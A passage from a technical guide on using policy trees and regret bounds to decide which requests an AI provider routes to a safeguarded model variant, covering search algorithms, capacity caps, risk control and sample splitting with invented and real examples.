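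Rounding makes deeper searches feasible because it leaves fewer distinct values, and the program only has to try cut-offs between them. A risk score with 20,000 distinct values has 19,999 cut-offs. Rounded to two decimal places, it has at most 100, and a yes-or-no feature has one. Zhou, Athey and Wager (2018) show in *Offline Multi-Action Policy Learning* that at every level except the last, the number of questions falls from $PN$ to roughly the total number of distinct values across all features. Ten features with 100 values each offer about 1,000 questions instead of 200,000. A depth-three tree has two levels above the last, so the work should fall by a factor of about 200², or 40,000.

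The package doesn't achieve all of this in practice. Its manual, *Policy Learning via Doubly Robust Empirical Welfare Maximization over Trees* (Sverdrup, Kanodia and colleagues, 2026), gives the running time with binary features as roughly proportional to the number of observations. But when Cussens and colleagues doubled the observations from 5,000 to 10,000, with ten binary features and depth two, the time roughly quadrupled, from 0.4 to 1.7 seconds. This is probably because the package keeps each group in sorted lists, where inserting one item means shifting many others.

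Cussens and colleagues' own package, fastpolicytree, finds equally good trees much faster. It saves work partly by remembering solutions. "Cyber, then unverified" and "unverified, then cyber" lead to the same set of requests, so the program needs to solve that set only once. It also skips questions that can't win. Suppose the program knows the best total $R_{\text{old}}$ for one cut-off and then moves a set of requests $M$ from the right side to the left. The new total can't exceed

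$$R_{\text{old}} + \sum_{i \in M}\Bigl(\max_w \hat\Gamma_i(w) - \min_w \hat\Gamma_i(w)\Bigr).$$

If this limit is below the best total found so far, the program moves on without solving the two sides. With 60 binary features, 10,000 observations and depth three, these and other improvements cut the time from 41 minutes to 5.5 seconds. The gain was smaller for continuous features. The time for one search with ten continuous features, 2,000 observations and three arms fell from 12 hours to 14 minutes.

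A provider can also set policytree to try only every tenth cut-off. In Cussens and colleagues' tests, this typically changed the estimated value by 0.003 to 0.005 with 1,000 observations and by almost nothing with 10,000 or more. Rounding is usually the better choice for routing, because the provider controls where the cut-offs fall and because "risk score above 0.8" is easier to read and discuss than "risk score above 0.79316".

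### Where greedy trees fail

Most decision-tree software avoids searching every tree by being *greedy*. It picks the best first question as if no others would follow, then does the same for each branch. In the invented example, a greedy program would find the right tree, because the subject of the request is the best first question with or without a second one. Greedy search can fail when two features matter only in combination.

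In another invented case, a provider records whether an account normally writes in English and whether the current request is in English. If exactly one of these is true, the account's language has changed, perhaps because somebody else is using the account. Each of the four combinations makes up a quarter of traffic. Diverting a request gains 0.02 if the language has changed and loses 0.03 if it hasn't.

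Neither feature helps on its own. Half of the requests in English come from accounts that normally use English and half don't, so diverting them all changes the reward by an average of (0.02 − 0.03)/2 = −0.005. The same is true of requests in other languages, and of both groups if the program splits on the account's usual language instead. Since neither question improves the reward by itself, a greedy program leaves everything with the standard model. The exhaustive search tries each first question together with the best second questions below it, so it finds the tree that diverts only the requests whose language differs from the account's usual one. These make up half of the traffic, so the gain averages 0.01 per request.

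An engineer could fix the greedy program by adding a feature for "the language has changed", and a tree of depth one would then be enough. This is good practice anyway because it shortens the rule, but it only works for combinations that somebody has thought of.

Greedy search can also go wrong when the features are useful separately. Zhou and colleagues simulated data with ten features, two of which determined the best of three actions, and compared trees with up to two questions on each path. They measured *regret*, the value of the best rule in the permitted class minus the value of the learned rule. With 2,500 observations, the average regret was 0.039 for exhaustive search and 0.194 for greedy search on the same kind of scores. Choosing actions at random had a regret of 0.868. Greedy search still picked the wrong first feature with 10,000 noiseless observations, so more data would not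 have solved the problem. It picked the feature that would have been better if the tree had only one question, even though starting with that feature made the two-question tree worse.

To build a *hybrid tree* of depth three, policytree can find the best depth-two tree, keep only its first question, and then search for a new depth-two tree on each side. This takes a small multiple of the time for an ordinary depth-two search. It handles the language example, but it doesn't guarantee the best depth-three tree. If diverting a request helped only when an odd number of three features were true, looking two questions ahead could show no benefit, and the hybrid method would then miss a rule that the full search would find.

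Even after a full search, "optimal" means only that the tree has the highest total on these particular scores, among trees of this depth that use these features and the cut-offs the program tried. If a safety classifier systematically misjudged harm, the program would find the best tree for those mistaken scores. The tree also can't use information that nobody recorded, such as whether accounts were verified. Its estimated value is usually too high because the program picks it from a huge number of candidates, a problem called optimism.

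### Two other ways to build the tree

Some providers will need a rule that satisfies constraints, such as a limit on total traffic to the safeguarded variant. Under such a limit, diverting more requests on one side of a split leaves less capacity for the other. The recursive search can't enforce this directly because it solves the two sides separately.

Integer programming can find the best tree, but it is slow. It describes the whole tree with variables that are mostly zero or one, such as whether a certain question appears at a certain place, and gives the problem to a general-purpose solver. In a test by Zhou and colleagues with 500 observations, ten features and three actions, an integer program took three hours to find the best tree with two levels of questions. Their recursive search took under a second on twice as many observations.

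Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2021) developed a faster formulation in *Learning Optimal Prescriptive Trees from Observational Data*. "Prescriptive tree" is another name for a policy tree. Their method groups observations with identical features, which makes the problem considerably smaller when features are binary or rounded. They tested it on records of patients who took the blood thinner warfarin, with 3,000 patients for training and three possible dose levels. Finding the best depth-two tree took a few minutes or less, compared with under ten seconds for policytree. At depths three and four, the solver found good trees but couldn't prove within four hours that they were the best.

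The two methods maximise the same total when they use the same scores, so they should choose about equally good trees, and they mostly did. The exception was one set of warfarin experiments in which past doses had not been random, where Jo and colleagues' trees chose the right dose for 76% of new patients and policytree's for 73%. Jo and colleagues suspect that policytree's trees overfitted, because they gave policytree exact ages, heights and weights but sorted each measurement into five groups for their own method. If they are right, grouping values makes trees more reliable as well as quicker to find.

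The solver takes longer, but it lets the user limit the number of questions, the share of people who receive each treatment, or the difference in treatment rates between groups. A provider could use the last of these limits to prevent a rule from diverting speakers of one language far more often than speakers of another.

The *modified causal forest* is a Python package that estimates how treatment effects vary between people and can then build a policy tree from the estimates. *Enabling Decision-Making with the Modified Causal Forest* (Bodory, Mascolo and Lechner, 2024) describes its tree search, which adapts Zhou and colleagues' recursive algorithm. The package uses the forest's prediction of each person's outcome under each treatment, based only on that person's features, rather than doubly robust scores. These predictions should be less noisy when harm is rare, but they lack the doubly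 robust score's correction for prediction errors.

The package also handles features with several categories better. Other programs usually turn a feature such as subject area into a series of yes-or-no questions, so separating cybersecurity and biology from everything else takes two splits. The modified causal forest can do this in one, because it can put several categories on each side of a split. For speed, it tests 100 evenly spaced cut-offs for each continuous feature by default, so its "optimal" trees are optimal only among those cut-offs. Bodory and colleagues consider trees deeper than four levels difficult to compute with a moderate amount of data.

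### Choosing a depth

Neither study involved AI models, but both give some idea of how quickly extra depth stops helping. The first row of the table comes from Jo and colleagues' experiments with randomised doses, and the other rows come from Bodory and colleagues. In the warfarin row, the baseline is giving everyone the same dose. In the other rows, it is the treatments people actually received.

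| Data and outcome | Baseline | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin, correct dose | about 63% | 84.5% | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Medicaid lottery with limited places, people visiting a doctor | 51.70% | 52.88% | 53.48% | 53.51% |
| Heart catheters, patients surviving six months | 68.23% | 69.99% | 69.95% | not tested |
| Small loans, average return in rand | 497 | 652 | 678 | 701 |

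In every row, most of the improvement is reached by depth two. The last three rows call for some caution because Bodory and colleagues calculated them from the forest's predictions, and errors in those predictions would affect both the choice of tree and its measured value. Their loan results suggest that building a tree in stages reduces the return only slightly. A depth-two tree with one more question added inside each leaf returned 663 rand, compared with 678 for the best depth-three tree.

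Two is a sensible starting depth for a provider, because the tree has at most four leaves and the search is fast enough to repeat many times. The provider should also fit a depth-one tree to see how much the second level adds. It should add a third level only if that clearly improves results on requests that the search didn't use.

The amount of data per leaf is often a tighter limit than computing time. The invented experiment with 20,000 requests would contain about 190 harmful exchanges across both arms, an average of 48 per leaf in a full depth-two tree and 12 per leaf in a full depth-four tree. By default, policytree allows leaves with a single request, so one harmful exchange could create its own branch. A provider should raise the minimum to at least several hundred requests per leaf, and much higher if harm is rare.

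An example in grf-labs' online reference for the package shows how uncertain even a shallow tree can be. It fits a depth-two tree to 5,000 simulated observations and checks it on another 5,000. In all four leaves, the arm the tree chose has the higher average outcome in the new data. In one leaf, though, the averages are 0.36 and 0.21, with standard errors of about 0.1 each, so the other arm could easily be better.

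### Capping the share of traffic

A provider may want to cap the share of requests that go to the safeguarded variant, because computing capacity is limited or users will tolerate only so many switches. The modified causal forest enforces a cap by subtracting a penalty from the restricted treatment's scores and adjusting the penalty until the tree stays within the limit. A policytree user can do the same by hand. In the routing problem, this amounts to raising $c$, the penalty for lost helpfulness.

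Suppose the provider in the invented example sets a cap of 15%. The best depth-two tree diverts 10% of traffic, so it satisfies the cap. The best depth-one tree diverts all cyber requests, which are 20% of traffic, so it breaks the cap. Switching reduces harm for these requests by an average of 0.035 each, so if the provider raises $c$ above 0.035, the best depth-one tree diverts nothing. The second question is worth 0.001 per request without the cap and 0.004 with it, because the only depth-one tree that satisfies the cap diverts nothing.

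A cap of 5% is harder to meet, because every group in the example is larger than that. When $c$ rises to just above 0.06, the diverted share drops from 10% straight to zero. Jo and colleagues' method can be relaxed to let a leaf choose between treatments at random, so a provider could divert half of the unverified cyber requests and gain 0.002. But an attacker could then resend a request until the standard model answered it. Adding the risk score as a feature and diverting only the riskiest part of the group would be safer. Adjusting $c$ can also miss the best tree under a cap, since that tree may not be the best at any value of $c$. Integer programming searches for that tree directly.

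Tight caps can make the method much less accurate. In one of Jo and colleagues' simulations, about half of the population needed a certain treatment. Without a cap, the method chose correctly for as many as 78% of people, but when at most 5% could receive the treatment, it chose correctly for only 57%.

A cap also applies only to the data used to build the tree. During a wave of attacks, the tree will flag a larger share of live traffic for diversion. A provider that enforced the cap then would send the excess to the standard model when diverting it mattered most. It is safer to apply the cap only when choosing the tree, keep spare capacity, and investigate any sudden rise in the diverted share.

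## What the regret bounds promise

An exhaustive search finds the best tree for the estimated scores, but because those scores are noisy, it may not be the best tree for the provider's real traffic. Regret is the value lost by using it instead of the best one. Economists and statisticians have proved upper limits on this loss, called regret bounds, which shrink as the number of logged requests grows.

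### The bound for known propensities

Kitagawa and Tetenov (2018), in *Who Should Be Treated?*, studied two arms with known propensities, as in a coin-toss experiment. They choose the rule with the highest average inverse-propensity score, and their bound on its average regret is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{regret}] \le C\,\frac{M}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{v}{n}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of requests, $M$ is the width of the range of possible rewards, $\kappa$ is the smallest propensity of either arm for any request, and $C$ is a constant that is the same for every problem. The term $v$ is the *Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension*, which measures how flexible the permitted rules are. It is the size of the largest set of requests that the rules can split between the two arms in every possible way.

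In the invented example, depth-two trees can assign one request from each of the four groups in all 16 possible ways, so their VC dimension is four. Depth-one trees can express only six rules. These rules produce all four assignments of a verified and an unverified cyber request, but they can't produce all eight assignments of three requests, so the VC dimension is two.

A feature with thousands of values doesn't necessarily make the class more flexible. If a depth-one tree can split only on the risk score, it can't divert a medium-risk request while leaving both a low-risk and a high-risk one with the standard model, so its VC dimension is also two, however many cut-offs the search tries. For trees in general, Athey and Wager show that a closely related measure of complexity grows slightly faster than the number of leaves, but only logarithmically with the number of features. An extra level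 of questions therefore adds much more complexity than a few extra features.

Because $n$ is under a square root, halving the bound takes four times the data. A provider with 20,000 requests would need 80,000 to halve it and two million to reduce it to a tenth. Adding a level to the tree takes somewhat more than twice the data to keep the bound the same. A better algorithm can't avoid this in general, because Kitagawa and Tetenov also prove that any method's regret on some population shrinks no faster than $\sqrt{v/n}$.

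### Why the bound covers every tree at once

For a single tree chosen in advance, the estimated value is an ordinary average, and its error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The difficulty is that the search picks a tree because its estimate is high. Let $V$ be a tree's true value, $\hat V$ its estimated value, $\pi^*$ the best permitted tree and $\hat\pi$ the tree the search picks. The regret is

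$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi) = \bigl[V(\pi^*) - \hat V(\pi^*)\bigr] + \bigl[\hat V(\pi^*) - \hat V(\hat\pi)\bigr] + \bigl[\hat V(\hat\pi) - V(\hat\pi)\bigr].$$

The middle bracket can't be positive, because no permitted tree has a higher estimated value than $\hat\pi$. The other two brackets are each at most the largest estimation error for any permitted tree, so the regret is at most twice that error. A greedy search may miss the tree with the highest estimate, and then the middle bracket can be positive. Athey and Wager therefore warn that their bound applies only to methods that solve the maximisation exactly.

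The remaining step is to show that the largest error is small. With 20,000 requests and ten continuous features, there are about 200,000 possible questions. A depth-two tree has three questions and 16 ways to assign arms to its leaves, which gives roughly $10^{17}$ trees. But the largest of $N$ independent, roughly normal errors is only about $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard errors, which is about nine here. The true figure is lower because many trees agree on almost every request and so have almost the same error.

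If a rule could instead assign each request separately, there would be $2^{20{,}000}$ rules, and the same formula would give 166 standard errors. More data wouldn't help, because the number of rules would grow fast enough to cancel the fall in the standard error. A finite VC dimension prevents this by limiting how many different assignments the rules can produce.

### Estimated propensities and several arms

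A provider that learns from an old router's logs may have to estimate the propensities, and errors in those estimates carry over into inverse-propensity weighting. In an example from *Offline Multi-Action Policy Learning*, the errors in the propensities and the outcome model shrink in proportion to $n^{-1/4}$. The regret bound for inverse-propensity weighting then shrinks at the same rate, so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

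Athey and Wager recover the $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate with doubly robust scores. The accuracy of these scores depends roughly on the product of the errors in the outcome model and the propensities, so two moderately accurate models are enough. The scores also need cross-fitting. The result is weaker in that it holds only once $n$ is large enough, and the required size depends on features of the data that a provider won't know.

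Their bound also replaces $M/\kappa$ with a term based on how much the scores vary, which matters a lot when harm is uncommon. In the invented example, rewards run from −1.02 to 0 and both propensities are 0.5, so $M/\kappa$ is about 2, while the standard deviation of the difference between the two arms' scores is about 0.19.

The bound is still less useful when harm is rare. If the harm rates and $c$ were all a hundred times lower, this standard deviation would fall about tenfold, but the benefit of good routing would fall a hundredfold. The provider would need a hundred times as much data to keep the bound in the same proportion to that benefit.

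Zhou and colleagues extend the $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate to more than two arms, which a provider needs if it sends cybersecurity and biology requests to different models. VC dimension applies to choices between two options, so they use a more general measure of complexity and show that trees of fixed depth easily satisfy its conditions.

| Result | Arms | Propensities | Regret shrinks in proportion to | Sample size |
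|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitagawa and Tetenov | two | known | $1/\sqrt{n}$ | any |
| Athey and Wager | two | known or estimated | $1/\sqrt{n}$ | large |
| Zhou and colleagues | two or more | known or estimated | $1/\sqrt{n}$ | large |

### How large the bounds are

The bounds describe how regret changes with the amount of data much better than they predict its size. Zhou and colleagues give explicit constants for one part of their proof, a limit on how well the permitted rules can fit random noise. With the invented harm rates and 20,000 requests, the main term of this limit alone is above 0.4, but the worst possible rule in the example, which diverts everything except the unverified cyber requests, has a regret of 0.019.

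The actual regret is far smaller. The depth-two search occasionally makes a mistake about verified cyber requests, which results in a regret of 0.001 when it happens and an average of about 0.00003 over repeated experiments. For comparison, Kitagawa and Tetenov's lower limit on regret for the worst population, with the same range of rewards and the same VC dimension, is about 0.0004.

The invented example is easier than the worst case because every group has a net gain at least 0.01 away from zero. Kitagawa and Tetenov prove that regret falls faster, at a rate approaching $1/n$, when few people have an effect close to zero and the best unrestricted rule is one of the permitted rules. Regret can also fall abruptly as the sample grows. In one of Athey and Wager's simulations, whether treatment helped depended on two features in combination, and depth-two trees improved sharply between 2,000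 and 4,000 observations, when they began to split consistently in the right places.

### Conditions that safety routing strains

All three results require overlap, and low propensities increase the amount of data needed even when they aren't zero. Suppose a provider sends risky requests to the standard model only 1% of the time. Then $1/\kappa$ is 50 times larger than with a coin toss, so keeping Kitagawa and Tetenov's bound the same takes 2,500 times the data. Keeping Athey and Wager's bound the same takes about 25 times the data if every request has this propensity and the arms' outcomes are equally noisy, and less if only some requests have this propensity.

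Rewards must also be bounded, or at least very unlikely to take extreme values. A yes-or-no measure of harm satisfies this condition. But if a provider weights one catastrophic exchange as heavily as 10,000 ordinary ones, $M$ rises to about 10,000, and the provider's logs may contain no such exchange. This is another reason to write a fixed rule for the most dangerous subjects.

Independence is harder to ensure because one person can send many similar requests. If 20,000 requests came from 2,000 accounts that each sent ten near-copies, they would carry about as much information as 2,000 independent requests, and the bound would be about three times larger. The arm assigned to one request can also affect the next request. For example, an attacker who gets a weak answer from the safeguarded variant may rephrase the question until the standard model answers it. Assigning each account to a single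 arm reduces both problems, and the sample size is then the number of accounts.

The logged requests must also come from the population the rule will serve. Kitagawa and Tetenov show that if only the mix of people changes, reweighting the data to match the new mix preserves the $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate. Reweighting can't help with kinds of requests that are missing from the logs.

Finally, the bounds apply to the reward in the data. If that reward is a safety classifier's score used as a proxy for harm, the bounds guarantee a nearly optimal rule for the score, but regret in terms of true harm can include an extra term that more data doesn't remove. A provider can largely ensure overlap and bounded rewards by designing its experiment appropriately. It has much less control over changes in traffic and classifier errors, so these threaten the guarantee more.

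### What low regret leaves open

Regret compares the learned tree only with other permitted trees. If the provider in the invented example had recorded verification but not the subject of the request, the best permitted tree would send every request to the standard model. A search that found this tree would have zero regret, even though the tree's value would be −0.014 and a tree that also used the subject could reach −0.010.

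Low regret doesn't show that the estimated effect in each leaf is right either. A leaf with 1% of traffic could lose 0.05 on every request and add only 0.0005 to the regret. Athey and Wager point out that the theory needs less data partly because it doesn't require accurate effect estimates for every kind of request. This helps in choosing a rule, but someone reading the tree may take each leaf as a finding about the requests in it.

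Low regret also does not guarantee that harm stays below a limit. The best rule in the invented example leads to eight harmful exchanges per 1,000 requests. If the provider had promised at most six, this rule would break the promise even though its regret is zero. To keep the promise without splitting any of the four groups, the provider would have to divert everything except verified requests on other subjects to the safeguarded variant. This would reduce harmful exchanges to 5.8 per 1,000 requests but raise the diverted share of traffic from 10% to 60%.

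### Controlling risk directly

*Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies* (Joshi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from such a limit. Its method takes an existing rule, a fallback and a maximum rate of bad outcomes, and changes as few of the rule's decisions as it can while meeting the limit. The ideal solution switches to the fallback in the cases where doing so reduces risk most. In routing, these are the cases with the largest $h_0(x) - h_1(x)$.

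The method estimates this reduction on training data and then chooses a cut-off on separate calibration data. For each cut-off, it counts the bad outcomes among the $n$ calibration cases, adds one as a safety margin, and divides by $n+1$. It picks the highest cut-off that keeps the result within the limit, so it switches as little as possible.

If the fallback can never produce a bad outcome, the expected rate of bad outcomes stays within the limit at any sample size, provided that new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases. Joshi and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays, with "additional testing" as the safe action. The existing rule made unacceptable decisions in 4% of cases, and switching 6% of cases to the safe action reduced this to the 2% limit.

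A safeguarded variant that sometimes does harm doesn't qualify as a safe fallback in this sense, although a refusal might. For an imperfect fallback, the guarantee allows an excess of order $\log n/n$ and requires further conditions, including a risk estimate that varies continuously. A tree with four leaves gives at most four different estimates, so its risk estimate doesn't vary continuously.

Joshi and colleagues' model-routing experiment used an imperfect fallback. The existing rule sent every question in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, to a small model, Qwen3-4B. The fallback was the larger Qwen3-32B, which reasoned at length before answering. A wrong answer counted as a bad outcome. Each of the 20 repetitions used 5,000 questions for training, 5,000 for calibration and 2,032 for testing. They compared their method with randomly switching enough questions to the fallback to meet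 the same limit.

| Limit on wrong answers | Switched by the method | Switched at random | Computation saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 78% | 91% | 12% |
| 30% | 48% | 63% | 19% |
| 35% | 25% | 36% | 18% |

Average error rates matched the limits to the nearest percentage point. The larger model was wrong on 23.4% of questions, so sending it every question would have exceeded a 20% limit. A rule could get below 23.4% only by leaving the small model enough of the questions that only it answers correctly. Joshi and colleagues don't claim to have verified the conditions for their guarantee here.

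The experiment limited the rate of wrong answers rather than harm, and a safety router would need data that takes more work to collect. An answer key is enough to grade both models on multiple-choice questions, but calibrating on harm requires judging both models' answers to every calibration prompt. If a classifier does the judging, the limit applies to what the classifier flags. The limit is also an average over all traffic, so a low rate on ordinary questions could hide a high rate on virology questions.

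### Policy trees in real applications

No published study appears to have fitted a policy tree to safety-routing data. The closest evidence comes from other fields, including two studies of programmes for job seekers.

Athey and Wager used data on 19,170 people from a randomised trial of GAIN, a Californian welfare-to-work programme. The outcome was average quarterly income over nine years, minus a treatment cost of $140. That cost roughly equalled the programme's average benefit, so a rule could do well only by picking the right people to treat. The probability of treatment varied between counties, from 0.50 to 0.86. Athey and Wager left the county out of the data they gave their method so that it had to estimate these probabilities, then used the true ones to check its results.

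The table gives their cross-validated measure of improvement over random assignment, in thousands of dollars per quarter. The standard errors are 0.026 in the middle column and 0.028 in the last.

| Rule | With estimated propensities | With true propensities |
|---|---|---|
| Depth-one tree, doubly robust scores | 0.065 | 0.050 |
| Depth-two tree, doubly robust scores | 0.098 | 0.081 |
| Depth-two tree, inverse-propensity scores | 0.073 | 0.055 |
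| Unrestricted statistical model | 0.095 | 0.080 |

The depth-two tree with doubly robust scores did about as well as the unrestricted model, so keeping the rule readable reduced performance little, if at all. With estimated propensities, the four rules ranked in the right order, but each looked better than it did with the true propensities.

The depth-one tree was unstable. Athey and Wager refitted it ten times, leaving out a different tenth of the data each time. Six of the refitted trees assigned treatment to high-school graduates, and four assigned it to people with children. Rules with similar values can therefore give readers quite different explanations, so a provider should refit its tree in the same way before reading much into its questions.

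Athey and Wager also used race and gender to correct for differences between treated and untreated people, but left both out of the tree. A provider could do the same with an account's country if country influenced the old router but shouldn't influence the new one.

The Swiss results were less encouraging. *From Average Effects to Targeted Assignment* (Mascolo, Bearth and colleagues, 2025) studied 113,329 permanent and 34,229 temporary residents who became unemployed in 2014 or 2015. Caseworkers had assigned them to one of four programmes or to none. The researchers used a modified causal forest to correct for the caseworkers' choices, built policy trees from its predictions, and evaluated the trees on held-out people. The outcome was months of employment in the third year after the programme started.

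| Assignment | Permanent residents | Temporary residents |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers' choices | 9.04 | 7.99 |
| Trees of depth two or three, no capacity limits | 9.52 | 8.59 |
| Depth-three tree, capacity limits | 9.07 | 7.95 |
| Best predicted programme, capacity limits, no tree | 9.15 | 8.08 |

Without capacity limits, the trees sent everyone to the same programme, a temporary wage subsidy. The gain of about half a month came entirely from expanding that programme, which didn't require a tree. With each programme limited to its actual share of people, the depth-three tree gained 0.03 months for permanent residents, which is less than a day, and lost slightly for temporary residents. Assignments that didn't have to follow a tree gained 0.11 and 0.09 months for the two groups, so requiring a readable rule lost most of a small benefit.

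The tree achieved about the same employment as the caseworkers but placed only 33% of permanent residents in a programme, compared with their 57%. If programmes are expensive, that saving could be worth more than the extra day of work. A reward that included programme costs would have reflected it, just as the routing reward includes a penalty $c$ for each switch.

A provider should compare its tree with its current router and also with sending every request to the better single arm. If the tree barely beats the single arm, most of the benefit comes from choosing the right default model, which the provider can do without a tree.

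## Sample splitting and the overfitting it prevents

A provider needs a fair estimate of its tree's value to compare the tree with any other rule. The total from the search is usually too high, because the search chose the tree for its high total on the same data. The standard remedy is to choose the tree on one part of the data and evaluate it on another. This leaves less data for each step, and there may be too few harmful exchanges to split comfortably.

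### How large optimism can be

Optimism is the average gap between the chosen tree's estimated value and its true value when the choice and the estimate use the same data. As before, $\hat\pi$ is the tree the search picks and $\pi^*$ the best permitted tree. Suppose the estimate $\hat V$ of each single tree's value $V$ is right on average. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V(\hat\pi)] \ge \mathbb{E}[\hat V(\pi^*)] = V(\pi^*) \ge \mathbb{E}[V(\hat\pi)].$$

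The first inequality holds because the search picks the tree with the highest estimate, and the last holds because no permitted tree is better than $\pi^*$. On average, then, the selected tree's estimate is at least as high as the true value of the best tree, even if the selected tree is worse.

To limit the size of the gap, suppose there are $N$ trees and each estimate has a normal error $\varepsilon_j$ with mean zero and standard error $\sigma$. For any $t > 0$,

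$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[\max_j \varepsilon_j]} \le \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{t\max_j \varepsilon_j}\bigr] \le \sum_{j=1}^N \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{t\varepsilon_j}\bigr] = N e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ shows that the largest error averages at most $\ln N/t + t\sigma^2/2$. This bound is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2\ln N}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$. The errors don't have to be independent, although overlap between the trees lowers the optimism.

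In the invented example, diverting unverified cyber requests raises the value by 0.004. Each arm answers about 1,000 of these requests, so the estimated gain per request has a standard error of about 0.0097. The group is a tenth of traffic, so the standard error of its contribution to the value is about 0.001. If the provider searched 1,000 trees with similar noise, the winner's average optimism would be at most 0.001 × √(2 ln 1000), or about 0.0037, and about 0.0032 if the errors were independent. So even if none of the 1,000 trees were better than leaving everything with the standard model, the winner could appear nearly as good as the best real rule.

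The current example has only 16 rules, and most of them perform too poorly for noise to make them look best. Nearly all the optimism comes from the roughly 3% of experiments in which noise makes verified cyber requests appear to benefit from switching. In those experiments, the search diverts the group for an estimated average gain of about 0.002 per request, which inflates the tree's estimated value by 0.0012. Averaged over all experiments, the optimism is about 0.00004. The risk of overfitting is much greater for a provider with dozens of features, because the search can combine them into groups that nobody would have proposed.

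### Cross-fitting, honest estimation and held-out evaluation

"Sample splitting" can mean several things. The *grf guide* (grf-labs) uses the phrase for how to train the models used to compute the scores. *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (Athey and Imbens, 2015) uses it for how to measure effects in the leaves of a tree. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) uses it for testing a finished rule. Because the three share a name, a team that has done one may mistakenly believe it has done them all.

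Cross-fitting prevents a request's own outcome from influencing the models that score it. In the procedure from *Offline Multi-Action Policy Learning*, the provider divides the requests into several equal folds. For each fold, it trains the outcome and propensity models on all the other folds, then uses them to score the requests in that fold. Without cross-fitting, a flexible outcome model could memorise the rewards. Its prediction errors would then be zero, so the correction term in the doubly robust score would also be zero, leaving only the model's predictions.

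Cross-fitting does nothing about optimism. It makes each score fair, but the search still picks the tree that those scores happen to favour.

*Honest estimation* prevents the choice of splits from biasing the effects that the provider reports for each leaf. Athey and Imbens call a tree honest if one sample determines its splits and a separate sample measures the effects in its leaves. They illustrate the bias with a program that splits a population into left and right only if the measured difference in average outcomes exceeds some threshold. This difference is unbiased across all samples, but it is too large on average among the samples in which the program splits, because the program splits only when the difference is large.

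Athey and Imbens simulated experiments with 2, 10 and 20 features and compared four ways of building trees. When they used the same data to choose a tree's splits and to estimate the effects in its leaves, 90% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 74% to 89% of the time. With honest estimation, which uses separate data for the two steps, the intervals contained it 89% to 92% of the time.

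The search for a policy tree has already assigned an arm to each leaf, so the team needs the second sample only to measure how much each choice gains. If the team changes a leaf's arm because of these measurements, it has used the second sample to choose the rule and needs further data to estimate the rule's value.

Held-out evaluation keeps overfitting from distorting the estimated value of the whole rule. The requests used for it must have had no influence on the tree, including its depth, features and minimum leaf size. The same requests can also provide honest estimates of the leaf effects, as long as the team doesn't change the tree afterwards.

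| Practice | What the provider keeps apart | What it protects | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-fitting | a request's outcome and the models that score it | the scores | grf, if its forests produce the scores |
| Honest estimation | the data that shape a leaf and the data that measure it | the effect reported for each leaf | the user |
| Held-out evaluation | the data that influence the rule and the data that judge it | the value reported for the rule | the user |

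Sverdrup and colleagues describe policytree as a package that takes reward estimates as given, so it can't check how the user produced them. Its companion package, grf, cross-fits automatically. A grf forest averages many trees grown on random subsamples, and it predicts each request's outcome using only the trees whose subsamples left that request out. Users who get reward estimates from another model have to do the cross-fitting themselves.

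The packages' documentation encourages held-out evaluation but leaves it to the user. grf-labs' *policy learning* recommends computing leaf statistics on a held-out test set, but its own example computes them on the 15,000 simulated observations used to train the tree. In a policytree tutorial, grf-labs fit a tree to 9,000 of 10,000 observations and apply it to the rest. The tutorial computes all the scores before making this split, so the outcomes of the last 1,000 observations slightly influence the scores used to train the tree. The effect is probably small, but a provider can avoid it by setting the held-out requests aside before training any model.

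The word "honest" causes further confusion because grf's causal forests are honest by default, but a policy tree that the provider then fits to their scores is not. *How Do Applied Researchers Use the Causal Forest?* (Rehill, 2024) explains that each tree in the forest typically uses half of its sample to choose splits and the other half to estimate effects. This makes the forest's predictions less prone to overfitting.

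### What splitting costs

Halving the data multiplies standard errors by √2, an increase of about 40%. In the invented example, a search on 10,000 requests would wrongly choose to divert verified cyber traffic in about 10% of experiments, compared with 3% with all 20,000. Estimating the true gain of 0.004 on the other 10,000 requests would give a standard error of about 0.0014, so a test at the usual 5% level would confirm the gain about 83% of the time. Holding out only a fifth of the data would lower the search's error rate to about 5%, but the test would then confirm the gain less than half the time.

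Athey and Imbens found a similar trade-off in measuring effects. The ordinary version of their method used the same 1,000 observations to build the tree and to measure the effect in each leaf. The honest version used 500 to build the tree and the other 500 to measure the effects, and its squared error was roughly 7% to 30% higher.

Hou and Fernández-Loría (2025), in *Honesty in Causal Forests*, question whether forests should be honest by default. Forests without honesty predicted individual effects more accurately on 75% of the study's 7,004 datasets, which combined real personal characteristics with simulated outcomes. Honest forests needed up to 27% more data to match them where effects varied strongly between people, because each tree had less data for finding the right splits. Honest forests needed about 7% less data where the signal was weakest.

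Routing when harm is rare probably resembles the weak-signal datasets. But these results concern predictions of individual effects. Hou and Fernández-Loría still see a case for honesty in confidence intervals and hypothesis tests, and they suggest using different models for different purposes. If turning honesty off improves prediction, a provider could do so in the forest that produces its scores and still measure the leaves of the policy tree on separate requests.

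Splitting the sample is a bigger problem when harm is rare, because the held-out half may contain too few harmful cases to estimate the harm rate well. Suppose every harm rate in the invented example were a hundred times lower. The held-out half would contain about 1,000 unverified cyber requests, the most dangerous group, and about 60% of the time none of them would lead to harm in either arm. The usual formula would then give the harm rate a standard error of zero, which wrongly suggests certainty. If $n$ requests produce no harm, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at 95% confidence. For the 500 requests that the standard model answered, this upper limit is 0.6%, while the true rate would be 0.08%.

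### One split, repeated splits or cross-validation

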